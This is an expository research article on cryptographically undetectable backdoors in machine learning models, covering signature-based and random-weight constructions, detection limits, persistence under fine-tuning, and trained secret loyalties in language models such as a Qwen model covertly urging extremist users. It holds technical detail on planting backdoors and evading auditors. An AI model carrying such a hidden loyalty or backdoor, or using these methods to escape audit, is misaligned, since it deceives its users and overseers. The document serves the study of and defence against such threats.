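# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and what they imply about dispositions trained into language models

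## What it means for a backdoor to be undetectable

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a hidden change that makes the model behave differently on certain inputs and normally on the rest. For years, researchers studied backdoors in neural networks by trial and error. One group would publish a way to hide a backdoor, another would publish a detector that caught it, and a third would find a way to evade the detector. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) instead proved that, in some models, a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

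Language models raise a worry that looks similar. Someone might train a model to covertly favour a particular person or group, which would give it a *secret loyalty*. Lamerton and Roger (2026) did this on a small scale in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available language model, to urge users with extreme views to act on those views when doing so would help one particular politician, and to behave as ordinary assistants otherwise. The training used example conversations and no cryptography. Whether the 2022 theorem or any of its successors applies to such a model depends on the exact meaning of "undetectable" in the proofs.

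### Weights, triggers and dispositions

A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic on a large set of stored numbers, called *weights*. During *training*, an algorithm runs the network on many examples and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs fit. Training normally starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, so two honest runs on the same data produce different networks. Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, then *fine-tune* it by training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples.

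A backdoor's *trigger* is the input, or feature of an input, that activates it. The simplest trigger is a fixed phrase. A *trained disposition* is a tendency, put into a model by training examples, to act in a certain way across many situations. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, make roughly this distinction between basic backdoors, which are activated by a trigger phrase, and sophisticated secret loyalties, which would lead a model to work for an attacker in many kinds of circumstances without a specific trigger. They expect attackers to use poisoned training data for both. The loyalty that Lamerton and Roger built falls somewhere between the two, since it is activated by a kind of situation rather than a particular string of words.

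### The loan classifier and the formal definition

Goldwasser and colleagues use the example of a bank to explain their definition. The bank wants a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, to approve or refuse loans based on a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. It hires an outside company, called Snoogle in the paper, to train one. The bank then tests the classifier on customer records it had held back and finds the accuracy acceptable.

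Snoogle, however, has built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, say to the last digits of the requested amount, turns a refusal into an approval. Snoogle can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to customers who want a loan. The bank's accuracy check was unlikely to catch this, because records with the right digits almost never occur by chance.

The formal version has three algorithms in it. The first, Train, is the honest one. It takes samples from a data distribution and returns a classifier *h* that labels every input +1 or −1. The other two make up the backdoor:

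- Backdoor is also a training algorithm. It returns a classifier *h̃* together with a secret, the *backdoor key*.
- Activate takes an input *x* and the backdoor key, and returns a new input *x′* that lies within a fixed small distance of *x* and receives the opposite label: *h̃*(*x′*) = −*h̃*(*x*).

So far, the definition requires only that the backdoor work. Undetectability also requires that, for every data distribution, no efficient test can distinguish the classifiers Backdoor returns from those Train returns. The planter keeps the key, so the examiner sees only the classifier.

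The first requirement alone is easy to satisfy. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) describe a crude solution in which the program contains a password and checks for it in the least significant digits of each input. Anyone who reads the program finds the password and can use it too.

The second requirement implies that if Train produces accurate classifiers, Backdoor must too, because otherwise an examiner could tell them apart by measuring accuracy. Goldwasser and colleagues note that backdoored inputs must therefore be vanishingly rare in ordinary data. The definition covers only whether an examiner can tell that a backdoor exists, so someone might still disable a backdoor without knowing it was there. It also assumes a planter who holds a key and uses it to alter inputs. A secret loyalty needs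 no key, because it can respond to things that users say of their own accord.

### Distinguishers and advantage

A *distinguisher* is any test that receives a model and returns a verdict, clean or backdoored. Its *advantage* is the difference between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags clean ones:

advantage = | Pr[flags a model from Backdoor] − Pr[flags a model from Train] |

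A test that flags 6% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.01. A test that flags every model catches every backdoor but has an advantage of zero, as it should, because its result gives no information about which models are backdoored.

Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, express the same quantity as a game. A referee tosses a fair coin to choose between a clean and a backdoored model, and the detector guesses which one it was given. The advantage is twice the probability of a right answer, minus one. The test with the 5% and 6% rates answers correctly 50.5% of the time, so its advantage is again 0.01. Choudhary and colleagues also ran three existing detectors against their own backdoor for image classifiers and measured an average advantage of 0.12, equivalent to a right answer about 56% of the time. These three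 detectors did poorly, but a proof of undetectability also has to cover detectors that nobody has written yet.

A small advantage is more useful to an examiner who can test many models. An inspector who could draw a few thousand models from one dishonest supplier would notice that the 0.01 test flagged 6% of them, compared with 5% of models from honest suppliers. For this reason, cryptographers usually require advantages far below 0.01. The bank has only one classifier, and a single result from such a test gives it almost no evidence of whether that classifier has a backdoor.

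### Efficient tests and hard problems

The proofs mostly consider only *efficient* distinguishers, meaning algorithms whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. Here *n*, the "security parameter", measures the size of the problem, for example the number of inputs to the network. Cryptographers normally require every efficient distinguisher to have *negligible* advantage, meaning an advantage that eventually drops below each inverse power of *n* (1/*n*, 1/*n*², 1/*n*³ and so on). For example, an advantage of 2^(−*n*) is negligible, but 1/*n*¹⁰ is not.

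Not every paper in this line of work meets that standard. Choudhary and colleagues require only that the advantage shrink to zero, at any rate, as the network grows. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that one of the 2022 constructions has the same weakness, because its advantage tends to zero but is not negligible. Under either standard, the guarantee describes a trend and does not establish how large a network must be before a given test stops working in practice.

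The guarantee also depends on the assumption that some computational problem is hard. Kalavasis and colleagues remark that all constructions in cryptography depend on such a *hardness assumption*. The proof uses a reduction, which shows that any efficient distinguisher could be used to build an efficient algorithm for a problem that specialists have long tried and failed to solve efficiently. For one backdoor in the 2022 paper, the problem is finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Encryption designed to survive quantum computers relies on the same difficulty. For another, it is the planted clique problem, which is to decide whether someone has hidden a group of mutually connected nodes inside a random network.

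A proof by reduction is much better evidence of undetectability than a record of failed detection attempts. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one of the 2022 backdoors with ordinary Python libraries. They ran a series of statistical tests on the weights and outputs and found no evidence of a difference from clean models. This shows that the construction is practical to build, but a finite set of tests cannot establish undetectability. The paper leaves the reduction itself to theorists.

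### Black-box, white-box and statistical undetectability

How much a distinguisher can see makes a large difference. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient distinguisher succeeds by querying the model and reading its outputs. It is *white-box undetectable* if no efficient distinguisher succeeds even with all the weights in hand. The white-box guarantee is the stronger one, because an examiner who holds the weights can also run the model on any input. (Elsewhere in machine learning security, "black-box" and "white-box" often describe what the attacker can see. Here they describe the examiner.)

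Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* explains that the two grades match two reasons for outsourcing. A company with no experts hands over its data, accepts whatever network comes back and tests it on new cases. A company that has experts but lacks the computers specifies the network and the training procedure, then examines the result closely. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor from the first company in any classifier, using digital signatures. They could hide one from the second company only in certain simple networks, in which some of the weights are random numbers that training never changes.

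The crude password backdoor shows how much the grades differ. If the password is long enough, an examiner who can only send queries has practically no chance of guessing it, but one who reads the program finds the backdoor at once.

A third grade of undetectability drops the limit on computing power. A backdoor is *statistically undetectable* if the distributions of clean and backdoored models are so close that even unlimited computation gives little advantage in telling them apart. Total variation distance measures this closeness and equals the largest advantage any test could achieve. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves this property for a class of deep networks. In these networks, every honest model already contains the weakness that the planter exploits, and the planter's only advantage is knowing where it is. An unlimited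 search would find the weakness in clean models too, so finding it would not show that a model had been backdoored.

The statistical undetectability of the construction by Bogdanov and colleagues neither implies the usual white-box guarantee nor follows from it. The statistical distance between clean and backdoored models is of the order of √(*m*/*n*), up to a logarithmic factor, where *n* is the number of inputs and *m* the smaller number of values that the first layer passes on. With a million inputs and *m* = 100, that is about 0.01. A very simple test gets an advantage of this order by adding up the squares of the first-layer weights and flagging the model if the total is slightly low. The advantage is therefore small for every test, however much computation it uses, but it is not negligible even for a weak one. The usual white-box guarantee makes the advantage negligible for efficient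 tests but does not cover tests with unlimited computation.

### Indistinguishable from what?

All of these definitions compare two sets of models. Because training is partly random, Train can produce many different clean models, some more probable than others. These models and their probabilities form the *reference distribution*, and a claim of undetectability is meaningless unless this distribution is specified. The comparison is like telling a fair die from a loaded one, except that cryptographers can build pairs of distributions that differ in an important way and are still extremely hard to tell apart.

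Sometimes the reference distribution is natural. In the simple networks of the 2022 paper, the honest algorithm draws certain weights from a bell curve, so everyone agrees on what a clean draw looks like. In other cases, the claim of undetectability depends heavily on the choice of reference distribution. Kalavasis and colleagues prove white-box undetectability for networks that have gone through *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour. Their reference distribution consists of honest networks rewritten in the same way. A bank that expected an ordinary network but received an obfuscated one would have good reason to be suspicious before running any test.

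Choudhary and colleagues studied the harder case of a classifier that has already been trained. Its weights are fixed, and there is no agreed set of clean models to compare it with. They created such a set by adding a calibrated amount of random noise to some of the weights. They prove that, under a condition on the original classifier's confidence, every noisy copy gives the same answers as the original. Any sound detector must therefore treat the noisy copies as clean, they argue, and no efficient detector can distinguish them from the backdoored models.

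Eggen and colleagues reasonably object that this reference is no longer a naturally occurring distribution of weights. The undetectability argument works against a detector that must never reject a well-behaved model, but a real auditor may be willing to reject some. If honest suppliers do not add noise to their weights, an auditor who can recognise the noise could reject every model that contains it without rejecting any honest supplier's model.

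Choosing a reference is just as awkward for a language model with a loyalty trained into it. The model is trivial to distinguish from the original model before fine-tuning, but any fine-tuning changes the weights, so the difference isn't evidence of a loyalty. A more useful reference would be the population of models produced by fine-tuning on the same data without the poisoned examples. An auditor seldom has access to that population, and a proof would have to describe it mathematically.

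### What the planter controls

A claim of undetectability also depends on the planter's powers. In *Backdoors in ML Models*, lecture notes for an MIT course, Vaikuntanathan, Choi and Wu (2026) list what a planter might alter: the training data, the training algorithm's randomness, the algorithm itself, or the finished model. The white-box planter of 2022 runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random number generator. The bank could demand proof that every step of training was correct and still receive a backdoored classifier, unless it also checked where the random numbers came from.

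A planter who controls only the data is in a different position. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that poisoned data could achieve white-box undetectability, because existing methods already pick up statistical traces of it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, traces the routes by which a trigger rule can enter a model and finds that the existing cryptographic backdoors rely on routes other than the labels of poisoned examples. Fine-tuning data is the route that matters for secret loyalties. (Lamerton and Roger held slightly more power than that, since they also ran the training and added a penalty that kept the model close to its original behaviour in ordinary conversations.)

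The table sorts planters by what they control, with the main guarantees proved for each.

| The planter controls | What this allows | Undetectability proved |
|---|---|---|
| Training data only | Adding or altering examples, including fine-tuning examples | None among the cryptographic backdoors that Kaneko discusses |
| Random numbers | Choosing the supposedly random draws, with data and algorithm as prescribed | White-box for simple random-feature networks (Goldwasser and colleagues); statistical for a class of deep networks (Bogdanov and colleagues) |
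| Final weights | Editing the finished model before delivery | Black-box for any classifier (Goldwasser and colleagues); white-box for image classifiers, relative to noisy copies (Choudhary and colleagues) |
| Whole pipeline | Choosing the data, the code, the random numbers and the form in which the model is released | White-box for obfuscated networks, relative to honest networks obfuscated in the same way (Kalavasis and colleagues) |

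## Backdoors built from digital signatures

The most general of the 2022 constructions works on any classifier. Before the finished model is delivered, the planter adds the signature-checking part of a digital signature scheme, a standard tool for proving who sent a message. The planter doesn't need the training data or control over training.

### Signing keys and verification keys

The owner of a signature scheme holds two keys, a secret *signing key* and a public *verification key*. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the United States federal standard, anyone can check a signature with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce one. A scheme has three algorithms:

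- Gen picks a random pair of keys, sk for signing and vk for verification.
- Sign takes sk and a message *m*, and returns a signature *σ*, which is a string of bits.
- Verify takes vk, *m* and *σ*, and accepts or rejects.

A digital signature depends on the message, so a signature on one message is useless for any other. This stops a forger from copying it between documents, as they could with a handwritten signature, which looks much the same on every document.

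The signature scheme must be *unforgeable*. A forger receives vk and can ask the owner to sign any number of messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. The scheme is unforgeable if every efficient forger has only a negligible probability of producing a valid signature on a message the owner never signed. Goldwasser helped develop this definition in the 1980s with Silvio Micali and Ronald Rivest. Unforgeable schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. That is about the weakest assumption cryptographers make, and it is weaker than the assumptions about lattices and cliques behind the other backdoors in the 2022 paper.

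### The checksum version

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simpler backdoor that contains no signature. The planter divides the input numbers into *n* groups and picks a secret string *v* of *n* random bits. A small circuit beside the original network counts the non-negative numbers in each group and checks whether the count is odd or even. If these *n* parities all match *v*, a switch at the end replaces the original network's output with the sign of one input number reserved for this purpose.

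Each parity matches its bit of *v* with probability 1/2, so any given input activates the backdoor with probability 2^(−*n*). At *n* = 2,048, the paper's example value, no feasible amount of testing on ordinary records would find a match. But the planter can turn any input into a *triggered input*, one that activates the backdoor, by flipping the sign of at most one number in each group. Including the reserved number, at most *n* + 1 numbers change sign, and no magnitudes change.

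Like the crude password backdoor, this one is hard to find by querying the network, since *q* queries find it with probability at most *q*/2^*n*, but anyone who reads the network can find *v*. Triggered inputs also reveal the secret. Someone who knows the grouping can compute *v* from a single triggered input, because its parities are *v*, and someone who doesn't can work out the rule from enough triggered inputs.

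The problem is that the same secret is used to recognise a triggered input and to make one. A signature scheme uses a separate key for each task.

### The signature version

The planter now reads every input as three parts, *x* = (*w*, *y*, *σ*). The first part, *w*, is the bulk of the input. The second, *y*, is a single bit, and *σ* is a block of *n* bits in places where nobody will notice a change. The backdoored classifier is

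*h̃*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) = (−1)^*y* if Verify(vk, (*w*, *y*), *σ*) accepts, and *h*(*w*, *y*, *σ*) otherwise.

The model contains the verification key, while the planter keeps the signing key as the backdoor key. To get a loan approved, the planter sets *y* to 0, signs the pair (*w*, *y*) and writes the signature over *σ*. The verifier accepts and the model returns +1, whatever the original classifier would have output. To get a loan refused, the planter sets *y* to 1 instead. At most *n* + 1 bits of the application change. If the inputs are real numbers instead of bits, the sign of each number can encode one bit of the signature.

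The loan example is a little misleading, because a signature in the common Ed25519 scheme is 512 bits long, far more than the last digits of a loan amount can hold. The construction is better suited to inputs with plenty of unimportant detail, such as photographs.

### Why finding a difference means forging a signature

The original and backdoored classifiers can disagree only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Suppose that someone had an efficient algorithm for finding an input on which they disagree. A forger could then use it as follows:

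1. Obtain a verification key vk, without the signing key that goes with it.
2. Train an ordinary classifier *h* and attach a verifier containing vk, which gives *h̃*.
3. Run the algorithm on *h̃* to get an input (*w*, *y*, *σ*) on which *h* and *h̃* disagree.
4. Since they disagree, the verifier must have accepted, so *σ* is a valid signature on (*w*, *y*). Output it.

The forger has signed a message without the signing key or any help from its owner. If the scheme is unforgeable, no such algorithm can exist. The argument still works if the algorithm reads every weight, because the forger built the model and knows all its weights. This improves on the checksum, where reading the weights was enough to find *v*.

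The backdoor is therefore black-box undetectable. A test that only sends queries gets identical answers from the two classifiers until a query contains a valid signature, and the chance of that is negligible. Ordinary data won't trigger the backdoor by accident either, because if valid signatures appeared in real loan applications at any noticeable rate, someone could forge signatures by collecting applications.

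Signature-based backdoors depend on triggers that nobody can write without the key. The secret loyalty that Lamerton and Roger trained responds instead to a kind of conversation, which an auditor can write after thinking of the right politician. Thinking of the right politician may be hard in practice, but the difficulty of forging signatures doesn't make it harder.

### What triggered inputs give away

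Snoogle's customers each end up with a triggered input, and a competitor might buy thousands of them. The competitor could use these to learn how to make new triggered inputs for the checksum backdoor. This would not work against the signature backdoor because it is *non-replicable*, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help an observer make new ones.

The formal definition of non-replicability compares two attackers who both try to find a pair of nearby inputs that the model labels differently. One has only the model, while the other can also submit inputs of its choice to the planter's Activate algorithm and see the triggered versions, but may not use one of those in its answer. The backdoor is non-replicable if this extra access improves the chance of success by at most a negligible amount. Requiring that nobody can find such a pair would be too strong, because many classifiers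 have *adversarial examples*, inputs that are misclassified after a tiny change, even without a backdoor.

The proof shows that an attacker without access to Activate can imitate one who has it. The first attacker generates a fresh key pair, replaces the model's verification key with its own, and runs the second attacker on the altered model. The first attacker holds the new signing key, so it can answer every request for a triggered input. The second attacker's final triggered input cannot contain a new valid signature, since that would be a forgery. It must therefore exploit a weakness in the underlying classifier, so it also works on the original model. This argument requires the signature scheme to be *strongly* unforgeable, meaning that an observer also cannot convert a signature into a second valid signature on the same message.

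A Snoogle customer could therefore resubmit the same application, but could not raise the amount on it or clean a friend's profile. If the bank ever found the verifier, it could use the verification key to recognise every triggered application, but could not create one to demonstrate the fraud.

### The verifier is in plain sight

The bank would probably find the signature verifier if it inspected the weights. Eggen and colleagues point out that the verification logic is explicit there and easy to uncover. If an examiner can read the weights, the proof guarantees only that they can't feasibly find the triggers, but a signature verifier in a loan classifier is incriminating even without them.

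Goldwasser and colleagues made some effort to build a less conspicuous verifier. They chose a signature scheme based on lattices, in which a string of bits *σ* is a valid signature on a message *m* if it solves a set of equations of the form

*m* · *A*ᵢ · *σ* = *y*ᵢ (mod *q*),

where the verification key supplies the matrices *A*ᵢ and the numbers *y*ᵢ. A network with four layers can check them. The first layer multiplies every bit of the message by every bit of the signature. The second adds up these products with suitable weights, subtracts *y*ᵢ to leave a remainder *z*, and computes sin(π*z*/*q*), which is zero exactly when *z* is a multiple of *q*. The third layer tests whether each result is close to zero, and the fourth whether all of them passed. Accepting results that are merely close to zero does no harm, because a forger cannot find even approximate solutions.

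This verifier fits beside any classifier of four or more layers without making it deeper. Goldwasser and colleagues thought it would look more natural than an arbitrary circuit but could not prove anything about this. An auditor would still have reason to ask why a loan classifier contained a block of sine units whose final output was zero on every record the bank owned.

Earlier work left open whether a backdoor in a natural training procedure could be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. Kalavasis and colleagues later achieved both properties by obfuscating the whole network, including the signature verifier, but only when the comparison is with honest networks that are also obfuscated. In all these cases, the planter writes the verifier directly into the model rather than teaching it by example. Kaneko proves that the labels of poisoned examples cannot install a rule that is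 too hard to learn from them.

### A working version for images

The 2022 paper contains no experiments. Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built the signature backdoor for image classifiers and measured how well it worked. They kept the verifier as separate code beside the network rather than converting it into weights, so their backdoor is even easier to spot on inspection than the one in the theorem.

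To make a triggered image, the attacker writes a short message that includes the image's true label, signs it, and hides both in the least significant bits of certain pixels, where the change is invisible to the eye. When an image arrives, a decoder reads those bits and passes them to the signature verifier. If the signature is valid, the system swaps the score of the network's highest-scoring category with that of a wrong one.

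The table gives the accuracy of the ResNet-18 network on images carrying Ed25519 signatures. In the middle column, the message and signature are in pixels that the decoder does not read.

| Image set | Signature in the wrong pixels | Signature in the right pixels |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 categories) | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet (larger images) | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The figures in the middle column match the clean network's. A single wrong pixel keeps the backdoor from activating, which helps secrecy but makes the attack brittle. Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker's image reaches the decoder unprocessed, and ordinary compression along the way would scramble the least significant bits. Goldwasser and colleagues mention that the construction could be made more robust with error-correcting codes, which add redundancy so that a damaged message stays readable.

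The backdoor also required space in the image and extra computing time. An Ed25519 signature fits easily into a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values. A signature in Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers, is about 19,000 bits long and fits only into the ImageNet images. Decoding it there took up to 25.8 times as long as running ResNet-18. The published algorithm decodes every image, whether or not it contains a trigger, so a customer who timed the model could become suspicious without ever finding a trigger. The proof of black-box undetectability covers the model's answers but not how long they take.

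Ngo and colleagues also used the backdoor for legitimate purposes. One is a watermark, a hidden mark that proves ownership. The model's owner keeps a set of 100 images with deliberately wrong labels, which the model reproduces only when it also receives valid signatures. With the right signatures, the model matched all 100 labels. Without them, it matched 14% on the CIFAR-10 model and none on the ImageNet model. In another use, the model gives useful answers only to users with a valid key. Without a key, accuracy fell to 9.91% on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on ImageNet, about the same as guessing. These protections work only while outsiders are limited to queries, because a thief with a copy of the whole system could delete the verifier.

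### Surviving further training

A buyer who cannot find a backdoor might hope to destroy it by training the model further. Training usually uses *gradient descent*, which calculates how a slight change in each weight would affect the *loss*, a measure of the model's error, and moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss. The list of these effects is the *gradient*, and a weight whose entry is zero does not change.

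Goldwasser and colleagues argue that most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training by the buyer. The buyer's data contains no valid signatures, so the verifier always outputs "reject". If its last unit is a threshold, which outputs 0 until its input reaches a set level, small changes to the verifier's weights don't change that output. The gradient for those weights is therefore zero, and training adjusts only the classifier.

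They then prove something much more general. Every neural network *N* has an equivalent network *N′* that gives the same output on every input and whose gradient is zero for every loss. *N′* is about three times the size of *N* and one layer deeper. The proof is for networks made of threshold units and is surprisingly short. Put three copies of *N* side by side and let a final unit take a majority vote, by outputting 1 if

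*v*₁ + *v*₂ + *v*₃ ≥ 3/2,

where each *v* is the 0 or 1 that one copy outputs. Changing a single weight inside one copy can alter at most one vote, and the other two still carry the majority. The final unit is just as robust. The copies always agree, so the sum is either 0 or 3, and any threshold between those numbers gives the same result as 3/2. No change to a single weight has any small-scale effect on the output, so every entry of the gradient is zero and gradient descent never takes a step.

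This is less useful to an attacker than it sounds, because a bank that tried to fine-tune *N′* on new loan data would find that no weights had changed and would investigate. The attacker would do better to freeze only the verifier. The proof also assumes that the loss depends on the weights only through the network's outputs, which excludes weight decay, a common extra term that pulls all weights towards zero. It covers only gradient descent, so it does not show that the backdoor would survive if a buyer deleted units that never activate on clean data.

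More importantly for language models, the theorem is about weights that someone has arranged so that training cannot change them. A trained backdoor got into the weights through gradient descent, so those weights have responded to training at least once, and there is no guarantee that later training will leave them unchanged. Setting the weights by hand doesn't guarantee this either. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) compared three kinds of backdoor in classifiers of German traffic signs after retraining on Belgian ones. The trained and handcrafted backdoors, which were both in the weights, weakened. The third was built into the network's architecture, which training does not change, and retraining had no effect on it.

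How well backdoors in language models survive further training varies a great deal. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), fine-tuning on clean data cut the success rate of a simple trained trigger to 0% in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and below 5% in the 1-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.2. Triggers optimised for persistence kept much higher success rates. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), a backdoor that made a model switch languages faded slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean training. The rate depended on how the poisoned data had been mixed in, even though every mixture had worked almost perfectly at first.

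In newer experiments on *agents*, models that carry out tasks by running commands, how well backdoors survive clean training also varies. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes two ways of poisoning 0.1% of the text used in a model's initial training. One produced a backdoor that survived all later clean training in models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while the other produced a much weaker backdoor. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), the backdoor made a 7-billion-parameter agent run a command that uploaded a file. Additional clean training could reduce what remained of the backdoor, but training for longer on the original clean examples did not remove it.

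## Backdoors hidden in a network's random weights

An examiner who reads a network's weights can find a signature verifier because it is an added component. The second construction by Goldwasser and colleagues uses a training method that fills one layer with random numbers and never changes them. Without adding anything to the network, they replaced those numbers with others that look just as random but contain a hidden pattern. Anyone who knows the pattern can flip the classification of any input.

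### Random Fourier features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced the training method, *random Fourier features*, in 2007 to speed up classifiers that rely on a *kernel*, a measure of how similar two inputs are. Kernels require a lot of computation on large datasets, and Rahimi and Recht showed that a single layer of random cosines gives nearly the same results with much less computation.

For an input *x* made up of *d* numbers, the network computes *m* features, each of the form

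*φ*ᵢ(*x*) = cos(2π(⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ)).

The inner product ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ multiplies each input number by its matching weight and adds the results. Each weight in *g*ᵢ is an independent draw from a Gaussian (bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The phase *b*ᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The sum ⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ can be read as an angle measured in turns. A cosine repeats after every full turn, so an angle of 2.1 turns gives the same feature as one of 0.1.

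The classifier then adds up the features with output weights *w*ᵢ and returns the sign of the total:

*h*(*x*) = sgn(*w*₁*φ*₁(*x*) + … + *w*ₘ*φ*ₘ(*x*)).

Training adjusts only the output weights. The algorithm draws the *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ before it uses any data and does not change them afterwards.

### Continuous Learning With Errors

The hidden pattern comes from lattice cryptography. Much of that field relies on the *Learning With Errors* (LWE) problem, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005. Someone holds a secret vector *s* and publishes many random vectors *a*, each paired with ⟨*a*, *s*⟩ plus a small error, reduced to its remainder after division by a fixed number *q*. Anyone could recover *s* by solving linear equations if there were no errors, but cryptographers believe that the errors prevent any efficient algorithm from even telling the published values from random numbers.

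Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, defined a version for real numbers, known as CLWE. Each sample is a pair (*y*, *z*), where *y* is a vector of *d* Gaussian draws and

*z* = *γ*⟨*y*, *s*⟩ + *e* (mod 1).

Here *s* is a secret direction, *γ* is a scaling factor of at least 2√*d*, and *e* is a small Gaussian error. The "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The problem is to distinguish these pairs from pairs in which *z* is a random fraction independent of *y*.

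For the backdoor, the planter keeps only vectors *y* whose *z* is very close to 1/2, then discards *z*. In the remaining vectors, *γ*⟨*y*, *s*⟩ is always close to a half-integer, such as −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. The vectors therefore lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to *s*, so cryptographers call the distribution *Gaussian pancakes*. With *γ* = 20, neighbouring layers are 0.05 apart, while the vectors' positions along *s* follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1. Projected onto almost any other direction, the layers blur together and the vectors look like ordinary Gaussian draws.

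Some backdoor detectors look for directions in which data has unusual variance. They fail here because the variance is close to 1 in every direction, including along *s*.

The evidence that pancakes are hard to detect comes from reductions. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for CLWE would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for the hardest cases of certain lattice problems. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later gave a direct reduction from ordinary LWE to CLWE, and hardness results that do not depend on quantum algorithms.

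### How the key flips the answer

The backdoor key is the vector *ω* = *γs*. The planter draws every *g*ᵢ from the pancakes that belong to this key, so ⟨*g*ᵢ, *ω*⟩ is close to a half-integer for every feature. To make a triggered input, the planter simply adds the key to *x*. The angle of each cosine becomes

⟨*g*ᵢ, *x* + *ω*⟩ + *b*ᵢ = (⟨*g*ᵢ, *x*⟩ + *b*ᵢ) + ⟨*g*ᵢ, *ω*⟩,

which is the old angle plus some whole number of turns and half a turn more. Whole turns make no difference, and half a turn reverses the sign of a cosine. Since every feature changes sign, so does their weighted sum, whatever the output weights are.

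In a small example with three inputs, three features and the key *ω* = (2, 2, 0), adding the key to the original input *x* = (1, 0, 1) gives the triggered input (3, 2, 1).

| Weights *g* | ⟨*g*, *ω*⟩ | Phase *b* | Turns before | Cosine before | Turns after | Cosine after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, −0.35, 1.10) | 0.5 | 0.40 | 2.10 | 0.81 | 2.60 | −0.81 |
| (−0.90, 0.15, 0.40) | −1.5 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.31 | −1.30 | −0.31 |
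| (0.35, 0.90, −0.70) | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.40 | −0.81 | 2.90 | 0.81 |

If training has produced the output weights 0.5, 1 and −0.4, adding the key changes the total from 1.04 to −1.04, so the loan goes from approved to refused.

In the real construction, the inner products are only close to half-integers, so the total does not reverse exactly. An input whose total was almost zero might therefore keep its original classification. The theorem assumes that the trained classifier's totals stay a minimum distance from zero, and the planter makes the inner products close enough to half-integers that the error is smaller than that distance.

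The planter can make a key that changes only *k* of the *d* input numbers by creating a key with *k* entries, scattering them among the *d* positions and filling in the remaining weights with Gaussian draws. Such a key has length 2√*k*. With *k* = 100, its length is 20, while an input of a million numbers, each typically around 1, has a length of about 1,000. The hundred affected numbers still change a lot, by about 2 each. A smaller *k* makes the change less conspicuous, but the proof then depends on a CLWE problem with only *k* dimensions.

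Unlike the signature backdoor, this one is easy to copy. Anyone who sees an application before and after Snoogle's "profile-cleaning" can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it to flip the decision on any other application.

### Why the weights look clean

The proof of white-box undetectability is by contradiction. Suppose someone had an efficient algorithm for telling backdoored models from honest ones. Given a batch of vectors that are either plain Gaussian draws or pancakes, they could use the vectors as the *g*ᵢ, carry out the rest of the training honestly and run the algorithm on the result. That result would be exactly an honest model if the vectors were plain and exactly a backdoored one if they were pancakes, so the algorithm would tell the two kinds of vector apart, which is assumed to be infeasible.

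This argument still holds if the examiner also has the training data and the list of random numbers that the planter claims to have used. The planter only has to tamper with those numbers and can leave the training data and code unaltered.

With enough features, an examiner with unlimited computing power could search through all possible directions until the layers appeared.

The guarantee also depends on the first layer keeping its original random weights, but training changes the starting weights of most networks. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore call their construction a proof of concept, and they leave open whether a backdoor planted in the starting weights could survive training.

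### Building it in Python

Collins and colleagues published an implementation in September 2026 with 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a key that changed ten of those inputs. After training on 6,000 examples, the backdoored model was 68.8% accurate and a clean one was 68.4% accurate. Adding the key changed the backdoored model's prediction on 86.9% of test examples.

According to the theorem, the key should flip every prediction. Collins and colleagues traced the shortfall to the tolerance set in their code, which was the loosest that met one of the proof's conditions and let each inner product differ from a half-integer by up to 0.1. Across 1,200 features, these errors can shift the total by up to √1200 × 0.1, or about 3.5, enough to prevent many flips. With a tolerance of 0.001, the limit fell to about 0.035 and the key changed at least 99.8% of predictions.

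The tighter tolerance made the weights harder to generate. The simplest method draws Gaussian vectors and discards those outside the layers, which would have taken tens of millions of draws for the larger keys. Collins and colleagues derived a formula for sampling directly from the layers, so that no vectors have to be discarded.

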